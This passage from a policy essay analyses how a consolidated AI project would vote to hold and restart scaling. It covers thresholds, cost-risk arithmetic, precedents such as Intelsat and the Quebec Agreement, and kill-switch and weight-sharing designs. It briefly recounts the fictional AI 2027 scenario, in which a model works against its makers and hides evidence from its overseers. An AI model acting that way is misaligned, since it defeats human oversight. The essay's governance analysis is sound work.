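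Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence. Suppose that each of three tests misses a dangerous model one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000, but if they share a single flaw, all three will miss it one time in ten, a hundred times as often as a board that assumed independence would expect. Agents copied from the same model are likely to share flaws. They could also produce more studies than any board could read, and the larger body of evidence would look more convincing without being more independent.

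A consolidated project would make this worse if it kept only one family of models. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge, which showed how much the verdict depended on which model judged. Today a reviewer can compare models from several companies. A merged project would have to deliberately preserve those separate model families, and should do so before the hold begins.

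The board could also measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) corrupted claims in agent-written reports and tested whether AI auditors could identify them. The board's staff could likewise plant errors in practice safety cases. If the reviewers found only half of them, the board would know that a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a safety case has none.

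Human staff should also rerun some of the experiments, choosing them at random so that the models cannot predict which. If one experiment in 20 is faulty, rerunning 20 gives about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad result, and rerunning 60 gives about 95 percent. The hold would have to be long enough to allow for these reruns. Reruns would not reveal a flawed assumption shared by every experiment, since each would give the same wrong answer.

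## Setting the votes and time limits for holding and restarting

Board members will sometimes draw different conclusions from the same safety case, even with planted errors, repeated experiments and full access to the records. A project therefore has to decide in advance how many of them must agree before scaling stops or restarts, and what happens if they still disagree at the deadline.

### Why restarting should take more votes

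Hastings-Woodhouse bases her voting rules on the difference between a wrong hold, which delays the project, and a wrong restart, which may be impossible to undo. She would let a simple majority settle lower-risk, reversible matters, such as adopting a new testing method or changing what engineers must report. Resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority, as would passing a checkpoint. She does not say how large the supermajority should be, or how many votes it should take to extend a hold.

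A designer has to choose the number of votes needed to extend a hold and the number needed to restart together. Suppose a five-member board needs three votes to extend a hold and four to restart. If three members want to restart and two want to wait, neither side has enough votes, and the rules don't determine what happens. The simplest fix is to vote only on restarting and let the hold continue whenever that vote fails. Two members could then prolong a hold that they did not have the votes to impose. Giving two people that much power makes sense only if a wrong restart is much worse than a wrong hold.

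### A test for when to restart

Simple arithmetic can show how much worse it has to be. Let p be the chance that restarting now causes a disaster that waiting would avoid, and L the loss from that disaster. Let c be the cost of each month of delay, and T the number of months. The board should restart only if

p × L < c × T

The left side is the expected loss from restarting now, and the right side is the loss from waiting. L and c can be in any unit, but it must be the same for both. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, each month of delay causes a loss of 2, and the proposed wait is six months. The loss from waiting is then 12 units, so the board should restart only if it puts the risk, p, below 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent.

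These numbers are invented, and people who agreed on p could still disagree about the others. If L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.12 percent, and if L is 100, it rises to 12 percent. Someone whose worst case is a very damaging cyberattack and someone whose worst case is human extinction could easily differ on L by more than that.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI causes human extinction. They call that unacceptable and propose a halt that might last decades. At 2 units a month, a 20-year halt loses 480 units. If it removed the whole 10 percent risk, it would be justified only if L were above 4,800. People who count the loss of all future generations would set L far higher. But anyone who treats L as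 infinite can never approve a restart while any avoidable risk remains, so the test helps only people who give L a finite value.

The cost of delay is also in dispute. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to it. Investors would feel a hold at once, while patients who might have benefited from faster medical research would probably never know what they lost. Those who bear most of c are therefore more likely to be heard than those who would bear L, many of whom live in countries with no say in the project.

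The test also compares only two dates for a restart. Suppose restarting today carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and restarting in six months carries a 4.5 percent chance. Waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, so the board would restart today under this test, even though few people would accept either risk. The board also needs an absolute limit on risk, set by Congress or by the board itself.

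Even when waiting is better than restarting at once, six months may not be the best length. Suppose the first month of research during a hold removes one percentage point of risk, and each later month removes half as much as the month before. A six-month wait removes nearly two points, which is worth about 20 units, and loses 12 units through delay, so it is better than restarting at once. A three-month wait is better still, because it removes 1.75 points and loses only 6 units. At these values, each further month is worth waiting for only if it removes at least 0.2 points. A board could ask its risk-monitoring team every month to estimate how much risk another month would remove.

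The limit also has to allow for risks that grow during a hold, such as a careless rival taking the lead. If waiting has a chance q of causing an equally bad disaster, the limit on p rises by q. With q at 1 percent, the board could restart at any risk below 2.2 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, q would start to rise steeply at about the time the six-month hold in the example ended.

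Board members will disagree about p. Suppose three of five members put it at 0.1 percent and the other two at 5 percent. The average is just over 2 percent, so the test favors waiting if all five are equally credible. The three could still restart by simple majority, but the board would wait if a restart needed four votes.

### How often a five-member board would be wrong

A stricter voting rule prevents some unsafe restarts but also some safe ones. The table assumes that each of five members misjudges a safety case 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The 30 percent is invented, since nobody has measured error rates for a board like this. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that every member trusts the same misleading test.

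| Votes needed to restart | Unsafe restart passes | Safe restart refused | Unsafe restart passes, with a shared misleading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| Four | 3% | 47% | 13% |
| Five | 0.2% | 83% | 10.2% |

If a restart needs three votes, an unsafe one passes when at least three members are wrong. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent, because there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the chances that four or five are wrong gives 16 percent. A safe restart fails equally often, because defeating it also takes at least three mistaken members.

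When a restart needs four votes, an unsafe one passes only 3 percent of the time. But two mistaken members can then block a safe restart, which happens 47 percent of the time.

Whether requiring four votes is better than requiring three depends on what share of the proposals that reach the board are unsafe. This comparison keeps the loss from a disaster at 1,000 units and assumes that every unsafe restart causes a disaster and every mistaken refusal causes a six-month delay, which counts as 12 units. Requiring the fourth vote prevents about 132 units of loss per unsafe proposal and adds about 4 per safe one, so it is better if more than about one proposal in 37 is unsafe. Few people who want a hold at all would expect the share of unsafe proposals to be lower than that.

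A team that loses the vote may try again. If members judged the case afresh each time, an unsafe proposal with a 3 percent chance of passing on the first vote would have a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in five votes, which is nearly as bad as the three-vote rule. The board could prevent this by refusing to vote again until the team brings new evidence.

Requiring more votes does little to prevent an error that all the members share. If one misleading test convinces everyone that a model is safe, the restart passes whatever majority is required. If the test has a 10 percent chance of misleading everyone, an unsafe restart passes more than 10 percent of the time even when the board must be unanimous. Adding a second test would help more than requiring a fifth vote. Suppose the second test also misleads 10 percent of the time, independently of the first, and the members are all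 fooled only when both tests are wrong. With four votes needed, the chance that an unsafe restart passes falls from 13 percent to 4 percent.

These figures assume that each member has one equal vote. A consortium that weighted votes by state would have to work out its own.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), shows how much can depend on the voting rule. A committee of company and government representatives oversees an invented company, OpenBrain. It must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that may be working against its makers, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and researchers find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

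Only two committee members have to change their votes to get from one ending of AI 2027 to the other. The committee would have stopped in both endings if continuing had required seven votes, and continued in both if stopping had required seven. The story is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although they think slowing down was the better choice. In the worse ending, the members also rely on the same misleading source. Agent-4's successor knows what evidence would make them stop, and it makes sure that none appears.

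The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan it does recommend, in which the choice is less stark. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes "carefully reasoned interventions" that would spread development over many years, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A board that could approve small increases in scale would not have to choose between a full restart and no restart.

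### How a hold should end

Besides choosing the majority, a designer has to say what ends a hold. An open-ended hold lasts until someone with authority lifts it. A hold with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. A conditional hold ends only when the project has met stated conditions, such as passing a set of tests.

| Kind of hold | What happens in a deadlock | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
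| Open-ended | The hold continues | People who want to keep holding |
| Lapses unless renewed | The hold ends | People who want to restart |
| Ends when conditions are met | The hold continues until someone certifies the conditions | People who want to keep holding, especially if they control the tests |

Suppose a hold expires on June 30, one of the five board members is ill, and the other four split 2–2 on whether to extend it. The hold would end, whereas an open-ended or conditional hold would stay in force. Anyone who wanted the hold to end would have reason to leave the fifth seat empty, skip the meeting or send in the evidence late. Opponents of a restart could use the same tactics to prolong an open-ended hold.

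An expiry date forces people to reconsider the decision, and protects against a hold that continues only because nobody has bothered to end it or because it suits a leader politically. But renewal can become routine, as it has for the national emergency over Iran. One remedy is to require more votes for each renewal, for instance two for the first, three for the second and four for the third. This makes a restart steadily easier, which makes sense only if the risks of waiting are growing or the research has stopped producing results.

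Conditions for restarting give researchers a goal and make it harder for a president to end a hold on a whim. But they are hard to write. If nobody can meet them, the hold is open-ended in practice. If they are vague, whoever certifies that the project has met them has to settle the dispute. A test that looked demanding at the start of a hold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, so the board also needs a voting rule for changing the conditions.

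A designer can combine the three. An emergency stop could lapse within days unless the board confirmed it, because the engineer who called it had little time to think. A confirmed hold could then last until four members accepted a safety case. To prevent the hold from becoming permanent through neglect, the rules could require the board to vote on fixed dates and publish its reasons. If a vote failed, the hold would continue, so a boycott or an empty seat could not cause a restart.

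### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already tried a conditional hold on dangerous research. After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Department of Health and Human Services announced the hold on October 17 of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. It applied to some gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the respiratory tract.

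The government could halt work under its own contracts, but it could only ask scientists with existing grants or private money to stop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause (U.S. Government, 2014). The agency that funded a project decided whether the pause covered it, and the agency's head could exempt work judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An AI project that could interpret and waive its own hold would probably also continue some of the work.

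Two bodies gave advice. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, was to draft recommendations, and the National Research Council was to hold conferences where other scientists could respond. In November 2014 the NSABB (2014) discussed a draft statement of its members' questions and concerns about the pause itself.

The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on this research. The U.S. Government (2014) estimated six months for the advice and three more for the policy, and aimed to finish in less than a year. The advisory board delivered its final recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The White House issued guidance to departments in January 2017, days before a new president took office, and the health department published its framework on December 19, 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months (*Notice Announcing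 the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

The overrun would have changed the result of the restart test. If each month of delay loses 2 units, a 12-month hold loses 24 units and a 38-month hold loses 76. With L at 1,000, removing a 3 percent risk saves an expected 30 units, which justifies the 12-month hold but not the 38-month one. A board should therefore run the test with the length it expects, which may be much longer than the one it announces.

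The government could also meet the condition for ending the pause on its own, by adopting a policy, without anyone having to show that the research had become safer. The framework did add a safeguard by requiring experts from several fields to review risky proposals at department level before NIH could fund them. It covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful, instead of three named kinds of virus. Collins nevertheless said the new policy was not a significant shift. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists were relieved to resume their experiments, while experts who had taken part in the discussions said that important questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly. Longtime critics still doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks.

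The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, partly because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The replacement came out in the summer of 2026, most of a year late.

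The new policy bars government funding for seven kinds of experiment and replaces the funding agencies' own reviews with an independent committee, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

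Both pauses lasted far longer than planned, probably because the officials who had to write the new rules were little affected by the delay. An AI hold might come under more pressure to end, because a hold on a consolidated project would stop all frontier training in the country, while the 2014 pause affected a few projects and left most virus research running.

### Lifting the halt in a draft treaty

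Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), slightly less than many leading models used in 2025. The treaty has no expiry date, so the limit would stay in place unless an Executive Council relaxed it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to relax the limit.

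The treaty does not list conditions for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue the work. They leave the details open, so either government could accept every condition in principle and still deny that they had all been met. The treaty would require a conference every three years to review how it was working, but the conference could not lift the halt.

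The consensus rule also makes the limit hard to tighten. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. This could become a serious weakness in a long halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the halt began. They would restrict research on algorithms for this reason, but if algorithms kept improving anyway, a deadlocked council would leave the old limit in place as it became less safe.

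A government that wanted to restart but could not persuade the other could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

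## Giving allied states a say

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China equal vetoes over ending a halt. In a project shared by the United States and its allies, the partners would start out less equal, because the United States has most of the leading companies and could threaten to go ahead alone. Allies therefore need a say that Washington is willing to grant and would later find hard to take back.

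### Nine founders and their votes

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a detailed plan for such a project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI, published the plan. MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member states would jointly own the project and ban frontier training outside it, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

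The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. China, other states and very large companies could pay to join.

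States would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member, would share 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages. Companies could buy some of it, but only states could vote.

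Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the voting clause of his draft treaty omits this.

If all the equity counts, the United States and the other eight founders have 67 percent, barely more than the 66.7 percent they need. If the eight have equal shares of just under 2 percent each and one of them refuses, the remaining founders have about 65 percent and need votes from outside the group.

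However, the draft does not specify whether unsold shares count toward the total, which determines whether the United States needs any allies.

| Which equity counts toward the total | US share of votes | US and the other eight founders | Can the US take a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

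In the second row, the United States has 52 of 77 votes. The count is the same if companies buy the whole 23 percent and their nonvoting shares are left out of the total. But the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other states had bought more than 1 percent of the project, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. Allies who wanted a say would therefore have good reason to make sure another state bought shares before the first major decision.

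Requiring six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision would protect the allies better than counting votes by share does. Any four founders could block a decision, however little equity they owned. Without that rule, the United States could outvote the other eight founders with the support of one new state that bought 15 percent, because the two would together hold 67 percent.

### What the draft implies for a hold

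MacAskill wants the project to be able to stop, and writes that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI was improving very fast. He would also accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers gained more control over it, including the ability to stop and start. Yet his list of major decisions does not include stopping or restarting training. It covers the choice of company, limits on the goals the company trains into the AI, deployment of a model, release of its weights, changes to the treaty and enforcement of the project's agreements. As the draft stands, the United States could both begin and end a hold by itself.

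The allies might get a say through the project's scaling policy, which needs two thirds of the votes to pass. They could refuse to support any policy that didn't require the same majority for every restart. This would work only if the treaty forbade development until the members had agreed on a policy, and it would work best before the first large training run. The draft says that development "will follow" the policy but doesn't explain what happens if there is none.

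Enforcing the policy would be harder than adopting it. Suppose it requires a hold when a model can do most AI research without help, and the United States denies that the latest model can. Enforcement is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The other members have at most 48 percent, so without the United States they cannot reach even a simple majority. Depending on the policy, the allies might be able to block a restart by voting, but they could not begin a hold that the United States opposed.

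The allies' influence also depends on how "deploy" is defined. If the term covers use inside the project, staff would need a two-thirds vote before using a new model for research, and the allies could extend a hold at that point. If it covers only release to customers, the project could train and use several generations of models before the allies could vote on any of them.

Another gap concerns training outside the project. Members may train their own models with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations if the project approves and they accept oversight to check that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. This approval is not a major decision, so the American majority could hold scaling inside the project while approving a large run by an American company. The project can also raise the 10²⁷ limit by an ordinary vote.

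A drafter could close most of these gaps by making every restart, and every exception during a hold, a major decision. Starting a hold should not be a major decision, because a two-thirds requirement would make it harder. The United States could then start a hold alone, while any four founders could block a restart under the rule in MacAskill's summary. The US government would probably resist this, because four of the smaller founders might have less than 8 percent of the votes combined. It might accept a rule that let four founders delay a restart for a fixed time but not block it indefinitely.

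### Kill switches and split weights

Votes would not help the allies if the United States ignored the results, so MacAskill also proposes physical controls. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. All would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. He wants these mainly to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists.

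He does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project but could not hold scaling alone, because a switch that cuts off a data center would stop research on existing models along with the training. An ally worried about one training run would have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down alignment research as well. Separate switches for training and research would solve this if the project kept the two on different machines and inspectors checked that it did.

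Giving nine countries a switch also means that any of them could stop the project by mistake or for ransom. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes of this arrangement, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." He also gives a milder alternative suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the eight allies owned half the chips in equal parts, one of them could destroy about 6 percent of the project's computing power. All eight together could destroy half, but training could continue on the American half. Because the destruction would be permanent, an ally would be unlikely to use this power in a dispute over a few months' delay.

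*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a shutdown switch that several states control jointly. Each state has a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centers a signed message. The machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine states and a minimum of four messages, the machines would stop only if at least six states went silent, so no state could halt the project alone. The host could not bypass the switch by cutting the data centers' connection, since that would also stop the messages.

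Any remote switch conflicts with Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to cut the data centers off from outside networks. The allies would need either a narrow, heavily guarded connection for their messages or their own officers at every site, whom a hostile host government could arrest.

MacAskill's other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can use them. He adds the condition "if technically feasible", and suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In practice, it would be easier to divide the key that unlocks the weights than the weights themselves. The project would write the key as a number, k, and choose five other numbers at random to make the formula

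f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Nobody keeps k or the random numbers. Six founders who pool their values have six equations for six unknowns and can calculate the key. Five founders have one equation too few, and every possible key remains equally likely if the project does the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock.

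Four founders could therefore keep a model locked by refusing to contribute. But any six could unlock it, even if the United States were not among them. Since half of the data centers would be abroad, those six might even run the model without American consent. A US negotiator would probably ask for a second lock that only Washington could open.

Locking the weights would prevent some kinds of restart better than others. A team can train a new model from scratch without existing weights, so the founders could not stop pretraining by withholding their values. If the project encrypted the new model as soon as training ended, the founders could keep staff from using it. The existing models would have to stay unlocked throughout the hold because alignment research depends on them, so a team that wanted to restart could copy those models and train them further.

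The host could also use its police or army to seize the half of the machines that would be on American soil. A switch built into the chips would take longer to bypass than one wired to the front gate, but engineers with months of undisturbed access might get around either. Nobody has tested such a system against a government that wanted to defeat it. Even an imperfect switch could make a seizure obvious and delay the host by some months, giving allies time to respond. As a last resort, Bostrom points out, allies could seize the data centers on their own territory.

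### How Intelsat shared votes and the United States lost its majority

MacAskill chose Intelsat as his model because the United States had a large technical lead in satellites and shared control anyway. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains why. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and his government hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them. The likely alternative, a private system owned by the telephone company AT&T, would mainly have served rich countries.

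Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. They reached agreement quickly, partly because few states took part, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone left the permanent terms for later. COMSAT managed the satellites and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

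Members voted in proportion to how much they were expected to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers also counted, which helped the United States because it had many such calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent from then on.

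MacAskill's plan would give the allies almost the same influence they had in 1964, measured by the share of their votes the United States would need to win. In 1964, the United States needed another 12.5 percent of the total vote for 14 kinds of important decision, or about 31 percent of the votes the other members held. Under MacAskill's plan, with all the equity counted, it would need another 14.7 percent from members holding 48 percent, which is also about 31 percent of their votes.

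If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain questions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the share of votes the United States needed from other members fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share. The European members could delay such a decision for two months but could not block it after that if those three sided with the United States.

A project could copy this rule for restarts by requiring two thirds of the votes at first and fewer after 60 days. The rule would reassure an American government that feared a permanent veto and give the allies time to examine the safety case. But an American government determined to restart would only have to wait for the 60 days to pass.

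In practice, Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously. The votes alone don't show whether members worked out compromises beforehand or whether the smaller members saw no point in opposing a country with a majority.

American dominance lasted less than nine years. The permanent agreements, negotiated from 1969, took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Members gained a procedure for setting up regional systems and a new assembly in which each country had one vote. The Americans had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and accepted this in exchange for control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite.

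Intelsat lost its near-monopoly too. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States had less use for Intelsat as a source of influence, and it was a private company by 2001.

MacAskill copies the two-stage approach. His treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This timing is bad for a hold, because a hold would probably come before AGI, while the temporary rules still applied and American power was at its height. Under a 40 percent cap on votes like the one of 1973, the other members could order a hold by simple majority, but MacAskill's schedule could postpone any such cap until long after the restart. The Americans might also refuse to give up votes later. Forethought concedes that if AGI increased the American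 lead, the United States would have less reason to make the trade it made in the 1960s.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share votes over a valuable commercial technology. It is much weaker evidence about a hold on scaling, because its members argued mostly about contracts, prices and types of satellite, and the armed forces had separate systems for their secret communications. The atomic bomb is a better precedent for how an ally's veto fares when national security is at stake.

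### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed on August 19, 1943, that neither of their countries would use an atomic bomb against a third party, or give others information about it, unless both consented. They also agreed never to use the bomb against each other. The agreement formally bound the United States for more than four years. Churchill left the terms for any commercial benefits after the war to the American president, since the United States was paying for most of the plants. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the full text.

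The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant sat on it for the United States, Field Marshal John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin for Britain, and the minister C. D. Howe for Canada. The committee was to agree on and review the program of work, divide scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. It had no voting rule, and its members answered to their governments. If they could not agree, the only higher authority they could turn to was Roosevelt and Churchill.

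On July 4, 1945, 12 days before the first test of the atomic bomb, Britain consented to its use against Japan. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee of his government's agreement, and that the committee took note.

The partnership began to break down as soon as the war ended. Arneson traces the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement in favor of "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help in building a plutonium plant. Truman replied that the phrase covered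 only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that his country had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to the results. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then tightly limited what American officials could share.

The promise about using the bomb survived this quarrel, but American senators disliked it. In November 1947, two of them, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, met with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Lovett explained that Britain had wanted this veto partly because it feared enemy reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. Allies in an AI project would have a similar reason to want a veto, since they could suffer from a restart they had not chosen. Lovett planned to get rid of Britain's veto and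 obtain most of its 3,250 tons of uranium. Vandenberg said that if those aims failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which badly needed it.

Britain gave up its veto through the Combined Policy Committee, which Roosevelt and Churchill had created to manage the partnership. The British negotiators arrived in Washington with orders not to give up any uranium, went home midway through the talks to consult their ministers, and returned ready to agree. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The United States would also receive all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years. The three governments recorded the new terms in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee on January 7, 1948, so that the Senate would not have to vote on them.

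In December 1950, Britain tried to regain some say over the use of the atomic bomb, after Truman's remarks to the press had suggested he might use it in China. At a White House meeting, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should write this down. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman said no, because writing down a man's word made it no better. American officials later argued that Truman had corrected the statement, and they asked the British to delete it from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

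Britain's veto was weak because it depended entirely on American willingness to honor it. The factories and the finished bombs were in the United States. Two leaders had made the agreement in secret, and senators who learned of it later felt no duty to defend it. Britain's main leverage was its uranium, most of which it gave up in the same deal. Today's allies have leverage through chipmaking equipment, which would be most useful before the United States had all the chips it needed. Forethought notes that American dependence on the Netherlands and Taiwan could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI, or could make them at home.

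The British case suggests that allies should get their veto written into a US statute before they hand over money, chips or research staff, and should keep something to bargain with later. The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would stop their own frontier training, much as Britain stopped its own atomic bomb work during the war. But half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, whereas Britain had nothing comparable to bargain with in 1945.

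### Buying shares instead

Bostrom cites the Quebec Agreement as a reason to distrust agreements between governments. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He says this is close to how the industry already works, so it could start without waiting for a treaty.

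The host government would have the main power over a hold. Bostrom says it could shut down development of more advanced models until they met safety and security standards. The company could also hold scaling itself, so a restart would need the consent of both the host and the company's management. Allied states would influence the company as shareholders and the host through diplomacy. They could also ban the company's products at home, and might sue if it neglected any legal duty to benefit the public.

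Allies' voting power would depend on which class of shares they held. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 99 percent of the shares had one vote each and the other 1 percent had 1,000 each, that 1 percent would carry 91 percent of the votes. An ally could then own a tenth of the company in one-vote shares and have almost no say over scaling. Bostrom suggests reserving the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and perhaps giving some of the strongest shares to the founders.

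Shareholders also lose money during a hold. Bostrom wants powerful people in many countries to own shares because they would then oppose any attempt to seize the company. The same people would have a reason to oppose a long hold, even one their own governments wanted. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit when a product could change the whole world. That may be true of a state that owns shares for its citizens, but it is less likely to be true of a fund whose managers are judged on quarterly returns.

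Bostrom's case for property rights rests on American law. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and foreign governments then have no remedy in US courts. But the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it.

This protects an investment better than a veto. One of Bostrom's own examples is the Black Hills, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux in 1868 and seized less than ten years later, after prospectors had found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. A court might likewise award an ally compensation for shares that the United States had seized, but the money would not undo a dangerous restart.

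Bostrom does not take a side on whether there should be one company or several, though he notes that a single company with a large lead would have more room to pause. Such a company could become a consolidated project if the United States licensed no other and persuaded its allies to ban theirs. The allies would then have given up their own programs in exchange for shares in the company, a promise of fair treatment and any data centers it had built on their soil.

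### Slow decisions, leaks and the people left out

MacAskill lists more bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project compared with an American one. The added bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to incompetent decisions and even a takeover by AI. He replies in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that the allies would influence only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project day to day. This is a reasonable answer for routine work. It also explains why restarts are easy to leave off the list of decisions the allies can influence, since every addition gives them another chance to cause delay. But the allies would vote on restarting only after the project had stopped, and a few weeks of debate among nine governments would add little to a six-month hold.

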